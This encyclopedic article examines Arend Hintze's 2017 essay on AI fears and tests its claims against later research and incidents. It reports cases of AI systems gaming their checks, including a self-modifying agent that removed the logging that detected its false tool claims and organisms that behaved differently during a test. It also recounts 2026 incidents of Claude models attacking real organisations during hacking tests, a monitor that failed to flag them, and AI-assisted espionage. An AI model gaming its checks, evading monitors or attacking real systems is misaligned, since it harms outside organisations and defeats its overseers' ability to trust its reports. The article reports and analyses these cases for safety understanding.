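# Arend Hintze's 2017 essay "What an artificial intelligence researcher fears about AI"

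## The essay, its author and its reception

*What an artificial intelligence researcher fears about AI* (2017) is a short essay by Arend Hintze, a scientist who breeds simple artificial brains in computer simulations. Hintze wrote it for The Conversation, a nonprofit website where academics explain their work to general readers. He names four fears: that AI systems will fail in ways nobody foresaw, that people will misuse them, that society will put them to the wrong ends, and that a machine more intelligent than humans will see no reason to keep humans around. Scientific American, CBS News and Live Science reprinted the essay. It also records what one AI researcher expected at a time when the most famous AI systems played quiz shows and board games.

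Hintze has a doctorate in genetics. In 2017 he was an assistant professor of integrative biology and of computer science and engineering at Michigan State University. He is now professor of microdata analysis at Dalarna University in Sweden. By the time Dalarna introduced him as a new professor, he had spent 14 years working on artificial cognitive systems, mostly ones that control virtual robots. In a paper from earlier in his career, listed on PhilPeople's *Arend Hintze*, he and four colleagues evolved tiny artificial animals that had to catch or dodge falling blocks in a game resembling Tetris. Dalarna University's *Experts in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes his research on how human intelligence evolved, how to regulate AI and how AI will transform society. His other papers include one on whether a person facing the trolley problem (the thought experiment about sacrificing one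 life to save several) has consented to take part, and one on contradictions in copyright law for AI-generated images.

General readers who knew Hintze's name in 2017 probably knew it from an earlier piece in The Conversation. In *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016), which the robotics site Robohub reprinted that November, he sorted machines by what they can represent. Reactive machines respond only to the present, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did. Machines with limited memory track the recent past, as a self-driving car does when it follows the speed of nearby traffic. A third type would understand that other beings have thoughts and feelings, and a fourth would be aware of itself. Hintze was partly responding to a White House report on AI, which in his view had stuck to "the boring kind of AI" and dismissed evolutionary research in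 half a sentence. He thought machines should evolve their own models of the world because people are bad at programming such models into them.

In the 2016 essay, Hintze presented evolution as a way to make machines more capable, and eight months later he recommended it as a way to make them safer.

### Accidents, and the case for evolving AI

Hintze begins the 2017 essay with the popular picture of an AI takeover, in which humans are locked away as batteries, as in *The Matrix*. He finds it hard to connect this picture with the "innocent virtual creatures" on his own screen. He wonders whether he might end up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb, and jokes that he would take the fame. He then discusses his fears under four headings.

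"Fear of the unforeseen" concerns unintended consequences. Hintze compares AI with the Titanic, NASA's space shuttle and the Chernobyl nuclear plant. In each case, he argues, engineers layered many components together. They may have known how each component worked without knowing enough about how they all worked together, and a set of relatively small failures combined into a catastrophe. He can see AI researchers making the same mistake, because they turn the latest findings from cognitive science into algorithms and add them to existing systems without first understanding what intelligence is.

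Hintze considers the mistakes of AI systems in 2017 minor. His examples of impressive AI are Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and what he calls "Google's Alpha", evidently the Go-playing program AlphaGo. If one of these errs, it loses a game, and the worst that can happen to an ordinary person is a lost bet. He expects the stakes to rise because people will give AI systems more responsibility as the systems improve. (A system with that sort of responsibility is now called an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs, to complete a task. Hintze does not use the term.) Since "to err is human", he concludes that a truly safe system is probably impossible.

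That last step is hastier than the ones before it. The three disasters are meant to illustrate complexity, where people understand the parts but not the whole, while the proverb is about designers making mistakes. Both are reasons to expect accidents, but more checking catches a designer's mistake far more reliably than it catches an interaction nobody thought to check for.

In the section headed "Fear of misuse", Hintze mostly explains why he is "not very concerned" about unintended consequences in the kind of AI he makes himself. The section is not about misuse in the sense of people using AI systems to do harm on purpose. It mentions no criminal, army or government, and the word "misuse" occurs once below the heading.

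Hintze builds artificial brains through neuroevolution, in which a researcher tests many variants on a task, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. In 2017 his creatures could only do simple navigation, make simple decisions, "or remember a couple of bits", though he hoped eventually to reach human-level intelligence. His case for the method's safety is that each generation gets better at handling the previous generation's errors. Problems should therefore show up in simulation, where researchers can eliminate them before the machines enter the real world.

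He adds a more speculative idea. Human trustworthiness and altruism are probably products of evolution, so researchers might breed for them too, by giving an advantage in the simulation to machines that behave kindly and honestly and show empathy. This might produce "more obedient servants or trustworthy companions and fewer ruthless killer robots". (An obedient servant and a trustworthy companion are rather different things to breed for, and Hintze does not choose between them.)

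All this is hard to reconcile with the first fear. If engineers fail because they don't understand how their systems work as a whole, a brain that nobody designed looks even worse. Hintze's implicit answer is that testing can substitute for understanding, a claim that experiments can check. The richer machines he hopes to evolve would also be less predictable than purely reactive ones, which do the same thing every time they meet the same situation. In 2016 he had called this consistency very good for trustworthiness, since people want a self-driving car to be predictable.

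Hintze addresses misuse in the closing paragraph of that part, conceding that neuroevolution does not prevent it. "But that is a moral question, not a scientific one," he writes. He says scientists are obliged to report what their experiments show, whether or not they like the results.

Hintze partly takes back this apparent indifference in his next sentence, under a new heading: "Being a scientist doesn't absolve me of my humanity, though." He says that, as a moral and political being, he has to consider what his work might do to society. So he separates his role as a scientist from his role as a moral and political being, without excusing scientists from the second. The separation is reasonable enough for reporting results, but less convincing for someone who builds things. Hintze's stated goal is to create human-level intelligence, and deciding to create something is different from reporting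 a fact about it.

### Jobs, wealth and survival

Under "Fear of wrong social priorities", Hintze says that researchers and society at large have not worked out what they want AI to do or become. He grants that this is partly because nobody yet knows what AI is capable of, but thinks people still need to decide what outcome they want.

Most of this part is about employment. Robots already weld car parts. Self-driving cars could replace taxi drivers, and self-flying planes pilots. Legal advice could come from a database and investment advice from a system that predicts markets. Machines may one day do every human job, including Hintze's own, with large numbers of them tirelessly researching how to make smarter machines.

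Hintze sees benefits in automation as well as losses. In his medical example, the patient benefits because an expert system with access to all recorded medical knowledge replaces a possibly overtired emergency doctor, and a robot with a perfectly steady hand performs the surgery. He worries about who gets the gains. In present-day society, he writes, automation pushes people out of work and makes the owners of the machines richer "and everyone else poorer". He states this as fact, without figures, and it is a strong claim, since "everyone else" includes the patient in his own example. He again calls the problem political, not scientific, and says that his research will not solve it but that he and other citizens might.

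The last fear, "the nightmare scenario", is of superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human intelligence in all areas. Hintze sums up the danger by asking, "Why should a superintelligence keep us around?" He could argue, he suggests, that he is a good person who might even have helped to create the superintelligence. He could appeal to its compassion and empathy, as someone who has these qualities himself. He could also argue that diversity has value in itself, and that the universe is so large that humanity's existence probably doesn't matter at all, by which he presumably means that people would not be in the way.

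Hintze finds it harder to argue for the whole species. Humans hate each other, wage war, distribute food, knowledge and medical aid unequally, and pollute the planet. He grants that there is also plenty of good in the world, but thinks the bad weakens the case for letting humans exist.

Hintze sets up the problem oddly, casting humanity as a defendant before a machine judge and advising the defendant to become a better person before the trial. The appeal to compassion works only if the machine has some. The essay already proposes breeding machines for empathy, but Hintze never connects that proposal to the appeal, so humanity's conduct matters only if the machine happens to care about it.

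Hintze thinks there is time to prepare, "somewhere between 50 and 250 years, depending on how fast AI develops", which means between 2067 and 2267, counting from 2017. He gives no method or source for this range. It could end with the first superintelligence or when one turns on its makers, and he doesn't say which. He writes that people could use the time to show why their creations should let them live, or they could decide that it will never happen and stop worrying.

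After a page on extinction, Hintze turns to the distribution of wealth in his last two sentences. Whatever the physical threat, he writes, superintelligences also pose "a political and economic danger". If people do not find a better way to distribute wealth, they will have fuelled capitalism with artificial labourers who serve the few owners of the means of production. This ending returns to the third fear and gives readers a reason to act even if they don't believe the extinction scenario. Hintze also seems to have been more confident about the economic worry. He describes its mechanism in the present tense, as something automation already does, while most of what he says about extinction takes the form of questions.

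### Reprints and reception

The Conversation published the essay no later than 14 July 2017, the date on the first reprints. Scientific American and CBS News kept the title, and Scientific American used the line about humanity as a subtitle. Live Science renamed the piece "Should We Fear the Rise of Intelligent Robots?" and told readers that a scientist would reveal what about AI keeps him up at night. The Alva Review-Courier, a local newspaper, put its copy behind a login.

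The reprints show the essay's reach and suggest that editors thought it would interest readers, but they are not evidence that anyone at Scientific American or CBS agreed with Hintze. Under The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines*, anyone may reprint its articles if they credit the author and make no material edits, so an editor who needed a story on AI could use this one for free. The login in Alva is also within the rules, which allow paywalls but forbid selling an article separately.

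Parts of the essay were omitted or changed as it was republished. On 11 August 2017 a blog on ethics and psychology excerpted only the nightmare scenario, without comment. The excerpt stops just before Hintze turns to wealth, so it covers only extinction.

NASA in Arabic's *مخاوف باحث*, a translation from February 2018, has a headline that means roughly "A researcher's fears: will AI destroy us?" It names the website ScienceAlert as its source and presents the text as an interview. It also gets two important sentences backwards. Where Hintze wrote that a mistake by Watson or AlphaGo costs only a game, the Arabic has any mistake making these machines dangerous. And the question that the whole last part turns on, why a superintelligence should keep humans around, comes out as why humans should keep a superintelligence around. (Arguably the better question, but not his.)

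SecureWorld (2019), the news team of a cybersecurity conference business, published a short summary of the essay in January 2019, without assessing its argument. The summary lists the four fears, calling the first one fear of the "unseen", and reports that Hintze is a bit surprised to find so much fear of AI, although he had written that the fear was "perhaps unsurprising". It ends with the hope that there is a good answer to his question about superintelligence, followed by a link to a conference talk on the rise of the robots.

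No sustained critique of the essay has come to light, from AI researchers or anyone else. Searches of the web, the preprint server arXiv and the medical index PubMed turned up no scholarly citations, courses that assign it or discussion threads. This is only limited evidence that none exist, because course reading lists are often private and neither database is designed to find passing references to magazine articles. The Alva Review-Courier's page shows no reader comments, but the article is behind a login, so this is almost no evidence of how readers responded. The Conversation requires websites that reprint its articles to include an invisible counter and shares the data with the author, so some readership figures should exist, but no public total has surfaced.

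The 2016 essay received more attention. It led to a radio interview with Michigan Public in January 2017, and *4 Types of AI*, an introduction for students by the online-course company Coursera, credits Hintze with defining the four types. This may be mostly because a classification is easy to reuse.

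## What experiments show about evolving safe AI

Hintze claims that simulation will expose errors early in neuroevolution and that researchers might breed machines to be kind. Both claims depend on what the breeding process can detect.

### How the creatures evolve

The creatures run on networks of small logic gates that Hintze's group calls Markov Brains. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes the design. A brain has a row of nodes, each holding a number (in the simplest versions, 0 or 1). Some nodes are sensors, some control motors, and the rest serve as memory. Each gate reads a few nodes and writes to others. For example, a gate with two inputs might write a 1 only when both inputs are 1. At every time step, the simulated world sets the sensor nodes, all the gates compute at once, and the creature moves according to its motor nodes. Since gates can read what other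 gates wrote to memory a step earlier, the creature's past can affect what it does now.

The wiring comes from a genome rather than a human designer. In the early versions, the genome is a list of thousands of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The computer scans the list for a marker, such as 42 followed by 213. The numbers after the marker describe one gate: how many inputs and outputs it has, which nodes it reads from and writes to, and what it outputs for each possible input. Most of the genome codes for nothing. A random change to the list can create, destroy or rewire a gate, or alter its logic.

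In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) used this method on a version of the falling-block game. The creature sits at the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join up. Blocks two or four squares wide fall diagonally towards it, and it has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. It has four upward-facing sensors with a two-square blind spot in the middle. Five of the eight patterns these sensors can show are ambiguous, so the creature needs memory to compare what it senses at different moments.

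Each population had 100 creatures, and every creature played all 80 possible games (20 starting positions, two block sizes, two directions). The fitness function, which is the score that decides which variants get to reproduce, started at 1. It went up by a factor of 1.1 for each success and down by the same factor for each failure:

$$S = 1.1^{\,\text{successes} - \text{failures}}$$

Turning one failure into a success therefore multiplies the score by 1.1², or 1.21. Because a creature's chance of reproducing was proportional to its score, one fewer mistake meant 21% more expected offspring. When the computer copied the chosen genomes, each number had a 0.5% chance of changing, and occasionally a whole stretch was deleted or duplicated. After 10,000 generations, 18 of 200 separate runs had produced a Markov Brain that played all 80 games correctly. None of the 200 runs with a more conventional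 type of neural network did, though the best got 77 right.

### Which errors evolution removes

The falling-block game is about as favourable a test of Hintze's first claim as one could design. It has only 80 cases and every creature faces all of them, so a creature with a perfect score has no hidden errors in that game. Even so, 182 of the 200 Markov Brain runs ended without a perfect score.

Nobody can list every case that a self-driving car or a medical system will face, so a simulation can include only a sample of them. Selection acts only on failures that occur in that sample and lower the score. If a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 trials and each creature gets 100 trials in its life, a creature has a 0.1% chance of ever meeting it. A lineage, with one creature per generation, would meet it about once in 1,000 generations, or about ten times in a run as long as the falling-block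 one.

Ten encounters are probably too few to affect how the lineage evolves. Under the falling-block scoring, one mistake lowers a creature's score by about 17%. Most creatures never meet the situation, so the ability to handle it gives an average advantage of only about 0.017%. A rule of thumb in population genetics is that chance outweighs selection when an advantage is much smaller than one divided by the population size, which is 1% here. Even if the mistake were fatal, the advantage would be only 0.1%. After release, though, a million copies making 100 decisions a day would meet the same situation about 1,000 times a day.

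Researchers can get around this by staging the rare situation more often than it occurs naturally. Staging works well for dangers someone has anticipated, but Hintze's first fear is about unforeseen dangers.

Two creatures can also get the same score for different reasons. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2021), a later falling-block study from Michigan State, compared brains that had all reached perfect scores. Some of the brains routed information simply, while others passed it through as many as five steps between sensors and motors. The more complex brains lost more of their performance when the researchers mutated them, and the same was true of a second type of network. Brains with the same perfect score therefore differed in how robust they were to mutation. The study did not test how they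 handled new situations, which is a different kind of robustness.

### Exploits in simulation

Evolution can also make errors worse if they raise the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), the classic source, collects 32 anecdotes, some from the 1990s, from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. Several contributors were Hintze's colleagues at Michigan State.

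In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a carrier. Almost at once, evolution produced programs that scored almost perfectly. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on plane or pilot. Other researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, and tested whether its output was in order. The winning program passed by returning an empty list every time, since an empty list has no items to be out of order.

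Charles Ofria's experiment is the most troubling for Hintze's argument. Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and reproduced faster outside it. Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones. Organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their reproduction, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage in the real environment.

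The test removed organisms that looked fast during the test and left those that didn't, so none of this required anything like an intention to deceive. Hintze's simulation has the same purpose as Ofria's test environment, since it is supposed to show how a machine will behave somewhere else.

Lehman and colleagues also point out, in Hintze's favour, that an exploit reveals a bug that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Feldt's overflow helped start a field that uses evolution to test software. In many of the stories the researchers saw the problem, patched it and got what they wanted. Hintze wrote in his essay for The Conversation that "we will find and eliminate errors and problems through the process of evolution". In these stories evolution found the errors but then favoured the solutions that exploited them, so people had to fix them.

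The collection can't show how often this happens. Its organisers asked for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions, so uneventful experiments were left out. They write that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

### Evolution with language models

The problem also occurs in much more capable systems. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs. A language model rewrites the better programs in a population, a fitness function scores the results, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36.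 But the paper also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring. Some conditions, such as a function never going below zero, have to hold everywhere, but the scoring program checked them only at a finite set of points. A candidate could then pass while breaking the rule between those points, which is a mathematical version of the rare-situation problem.

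*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar problem. A safety team used AlphaEvolve to design better probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The team had to deal with unintentional reward hacking, in which programs raised the score without doing the job it was supposed to measure. The evolved probes also improved less on test data than their progress during the search suggested.

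*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an AI agent that evolves by rewriting its own code. In one experiment, the researchers wanted it to stop claiming to have used tools it had never run. They detected these false claims using markers that the agent's software logged whenever it used a tool. One high-scoring variant removed the logging, against instructions, so the detector could no longer catch false claims. Another lineage improved the logging and made real progress on the problem. The agent cheated more often when it could see the checking code, so hiding the test helps, though organisms in Ofria's experiment got past a test without any access to its code.

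Some newer agents can also modify the process that proposes and evaluates their changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when the objective changes between versions, a higher score may reflect a change in the agent, the standard, or both. Hintze's claim that each generation handles the previous one's errors better assumes that someone keeps the standard fixed.

The best recent evidence on Hintze's side comes from *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025). Their method, evolution strategies, makes 30 slightly randomised copies of a language model, scores them, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. The researchers compared it with reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a model by reward, on a task that was easy to cheat. The reward depended only on how close an answer was in length to the shortest correct one, so short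 gibberish could score well. Under reinforcement learning, models sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. With evolution strategies, they saw no such cheating at similar reward levels, even without the penalty.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of many slightly different models, and a cheat that works for one exact setting usually fails for nearby ones. If so, the method protects only against cheats that fail when the model changes slightly. Lehman and colleagues describe how an earlier team used evolution strategies to play an Atari game, and the resulting player exploited an unknown bug to raise the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The brevity experiment was also small, with one task, one model and four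 runs per setting, and the researchers were testing their own method. Evolution strategies may also have drawbacks that the reward doesn't measure. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a finding that they made two small language models forget more of their earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did. The evidence on forgetting is limited too, and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises one such result for relying on a single model, training task and benchmark.

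When a language model writes the mutations, it is unclear how much evolution contributes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that many independent attempts by a model can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. In those cases, the results seem to come mostly from the language model, with little added by the inherited improvement over generations that Hintze's argument relies on.

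### Breeding for kindness

Before Hintze proposed breeding machines for kindness, honesty and empathy, he and Christoph Adami studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Evolutionary instability of zero-determinant strategies demonstrates that winning is not everything* (2013). Each of the game's two players does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Other theorists had recently discovered zero-determinant strategies, which let one player dictate the other's payoff or extort an unfair share. Adami and Hintze found that these strategies can win one-on-one but do not last in an evolving population. As they spread, they meet each other more often, and they do badly against their own kind unless they can recognise it and behave differently.

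This is encouraging about bullying, but it does not show that evolution produces kindness. The result depends on players meeting others like themselves and facing opponents whose choices can hurt them.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that these conditions won't hold between AI systems and people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he writes that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Competing companies and armies would supply all three by copying whichever systems win. He expects this to favour systems that deceive, gain power and put their own spread first. Biologists explain much animal cooperation by kinship and exchanged favours, but an AI has no human kin, and people may have little to offer a system that outperforms them.

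Hendrycks and Hintze mostly discuss different kinds of selection. In Hintze's proposal a researcher decides what counts as success, while in Hendrycks's argument competition in a market or an arms race determines it. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this distinction in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a reply to Hendrycks, by comparing AI development to domestication, in which people choose which animals breed and can choose the docile ones. They accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. The comparison seems right for a laboratory, but it is less reassuring for an industry in which companies are competing, because a company may want a docile system and still copy the one that earns more.

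Experiments suggest that whether robots evolve to help or mislead each other depends heavily on the conditions they evolve in. Lehman and colleagues describe small robots that evolved to find food and avoid poison, and could signal to each other with a blue light. Under conditions chosen to favour altruism, they evolved to light up at the food, which helped the others find it. In some cases, once robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competitors evolved to flash blue at the poison. Under competition, some robots still lit up after finding food but parked behind it, where the others couldn't see the light.

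The starting point also matters with language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had AI agents play a donation game over several generations, with the highest earners passing on their strategies. Groups built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated much more than groups built on GPT-4o, although the selection rule was the same.

One result in the 2018 collection is more encouraging for anyone hoping to evolve safe AI. Researchers evolved digital organisms that secreted a substance useful to their neighbours, then made it more of a burden to produce. Most populations soon lost the ability, but a few kept it every time the researchers repeated the experiment. In those populations, the genes for helping overlapped with genes the organism needed to live, so a mutation that removed one was likely to damage the other. Engineers could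 perhaps aim to make helpfulness similarly hard to remove from an AI.

None of these experiments measured motives. A fitness function can reward behaviour such as sharing food, telling the truth or helping a simulated stranger. A machine that helps because it cares about others would score the same as one that helps because helping was rewarded, so selection can't favour either until they act differently. By then the second machine may be outside the simulation, as Ofria's organisms were when they sped up.

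Hintze could reasonably answer that human evolution also selected only on behaviour and its consequences, yet people still came to care about each other. Perhaps caring is the simplest way to produce kind behaviour across a huge range of situations, because it avoids working out each time whether kindness will bring a benefit. If so, a varied and unpredictable simulation would make caring more likely to evolve. But people also evolved to favour their own group and to cheat when nobody is looking, so an AI evolved in the same way might well have those traits too.

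### Two models in a loop

Hintze has since published a study that is relevant to his other worry, about engineers who understand each component of a system but not how the components work together. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), by Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau, appeared in the journal *Patterns*. The researchers connected two AI models in a loop that ran without human intervention. One model drew a picture from a description, the other described the picture in words, and the first drew a new picture from that description.

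Across 700 runs, the pictures drifted from their starting descriptions towards 12 stock motifs, including stormy lighthouses and Gothic cathedrals. Each model did its ordinary job at every step. A small loss of detail or a slight pull towards familiar scenes would be easy to miss in one picture, but it accumulates in a loop.

The researchers were studying creativity, not safety, and did not set out to test Hintze's essay. Their results support the modest part of his worry, that joining two working systems can produce behaviour nobody asked of either. They provide little evidence about catastrophe, since the failure was blandness, and a combined system that keeps arriving at the same dozen scenes is in one way quite predictable. The researchers also found the problem by running the system 700 times and examining its output, a kind of repeated testing that was not possible with the Titanic.

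## What has been observed since 2017: accidents, misuse and jobs

When Hintze's two connected models went wrong, they produced some dull pictures. He predicted in his essay that AI's mistakes would have worse consequences once people gave the systems more responsibility. By 2026 AI agents were working for ten hours or more at a stretch without a person approving each step, and some of their mistakes affected organisations that had no part in the work.

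### A test that reached the real internet

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' computer systems. The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). ("Alignment" means how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend.) All four incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, which companies run before releasing a model. One outside contractor had built the tests. The model received a fictional scenario and had to break into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

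In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site where programmers get their tools. The software was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. According to the first public account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model wrote early in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that everything was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

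In four runs of another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it worked out that the system was real. When researchers reran that model from earlier points, it usually carried on, so stopping was partly luck. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

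In July Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures, since the models had received false information about where they were. By September it no longer thought this explanation was enough. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence, but it did so less well when it was deep in a task that the evidence gave it reason to stop.

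### Small failures and a component that searches

Much of this fits Hintze's account of the Titanic, the space shuttle and Chernobyl, in which small failures combine. Anthropic and the contractor misunderstood each other about the internet connection. Nobody checked it before the tests or watched the logs during them. The instructions did not list which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that customers' versions have, which is normal when testing raw ability. Running without safeguards is fairly safe in a sealed environment, and an open connection matters less if someone is watching it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation alone would have prevented all four incidents.

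The best example of parts interacting came out afterwards. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews records of what a model did, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the record, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, and the monitor treated that description as true. The monitor therefore repeated the error it was meant to catch, a problem that is hard to discover by testing the two systems separately.

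Hintze's account fits less well where it assumes that the designers may have understood each component. Nobody understood Mythos 5 that well. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe, and its later investigation found no single root cause. The researchers also built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the setting was fake. Still, a rate of 82% suggests a tendency in Mythos 5 itself rather than a rare coincidence between components.

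Unlike a steel plate, a model can also look for a way around whatever blocks it. Mythos 5 hit several obstacles to publishing its software and tried one workaround after another until one worked. On a ship, small weaknesses line up only by chance, but an agent looking for a way through will find the ones that happen to line up, much as evolution found the bugs in its simulators. Hintze's theory therefore probably underestimates how often a system containing such an agent will fail.

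His theory also leaves out the decisions people make about parts they doubt. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure and stopping. There was weak evidence that this practice made the model lazy, and employees found the version without it much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls the choice a mistake. Similarly, engineers warned the night before the 1986 Challenger launch that cold weather might stop the shuttle's rocket seals from working, and managers launched anyway. Anthropic had much less warning, since its tests showed only a small difference between the two versions, within the usual variation. But in both cases people had some information about the part that failed, and weighed it against something else they wanted.

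We can't tell from these incidents how often such accidents happen. Six of the seven runs were found in a review of about 141,000 runs, but those were tests that asked the model to attack something, which ordinary users don't usually do. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe. Anthropic was examining its own products, although METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate as well. It is more worrying that the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. A company that doesn't search its records could easily miss an accident of this kind.

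### Misuse and who answers for it

Hintze gave no example of misuse, but there were many by 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an operator whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage used AI at every stage, from drawing up lists of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Spies normally lose time rebuilding their tools whenever security software learns to recognise them, but this operator had AI agents that watched for detection and rebuilt the tools automatically. The operator took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

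The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, used evidence published before December 2025. It found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI, and that its use in scams, fraud and blackmail was well documented. But the experts thought that fully autonomous attacks remained limited, TechInformed reported, because AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks with many stages. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Dave Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding that state services, criminal groups and lone individuals worked the same way, which goes somewhat beyond what the experts described at the start of the year. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

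Such cases show that a kind of misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Anthropic picked its most notable cases and can report only the misuse of its own models that it catches. The Safety Report also says that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-assisted crime are limited. It is also unclear how much AI added, since spies with these targets would presumably have spied on them anyway.

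Hintze's view that misuse is a moral question and not a scientific one has some merit. The spy, not the programmer who improved the model, chose to spy. Someone who evolves creatures to catch falling blocks can't know how a stranger will use the method 20 years later, and little science would be left if every conceivable abuse counted against a discovery. The same knowledge can also help defenders, though the Safety Report's experts are unsure whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI.

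The opposing view is that researchers share responsibility for the uses they can foresee. Misuse is not difficult to foresee here, because a system that writes working code can also help to write malicious code. Developers also have some control over how their models are used. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for abuse and cut off the abuser, as Anthropic did. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Publishing may still be the right choice, since it benefits researchers with little money, but on this view the developer shares responsibility for foreseeable misuse because it chose to publish.

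Misuse also raises scientific questions, which Hintze's division overlooks. It takes scientists to test, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could give such help. If scientists leave misuse to others, the people who have to decide about it will lack the measurements they need.

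On this view, responsibility depends on foresight and control. Hintze bore little responsibility for his simple creatures of 2017, and would bear far more if he ever evolved human-level intelligence. Anthropic accepts a responsibility to disclose misuse, which is a real duty but demands much less than deciding not to build a model.

### Drivers, doctors and researchers

Hintze's predictions about particular jobs have come true unevenly. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still do most of the driving. The Safety Report notes that leading AI systems pass professional licensing exams in medicine and law. Running an emergency room takes much more than passing an exam, however, and the report judges that AI systems still fail too often for many high-stakes uses. Emergency rooms still employ doctors like the overtired one in Hintze's example, perhaps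 with better software.

His prediction about his own job has aged well. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, a first scan picked out 9.2 million records and Claude reviewed them. AI systems also ran the simulated tests and graded the results for biased reasoning. That is close to Hintze's image of many machines tirelessly doing research on machines. People still designed the investigation, and argued about what it means for a model to believe something. (Whether AI will soon take over that part too is a matter of forecasts.)

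### The missing office jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued. Extending that growth path to the present gives about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number is about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute this to companies not hiring, rather than to layoffs. Employment can fall without layoffs when companies don't replace people who retire or leave.

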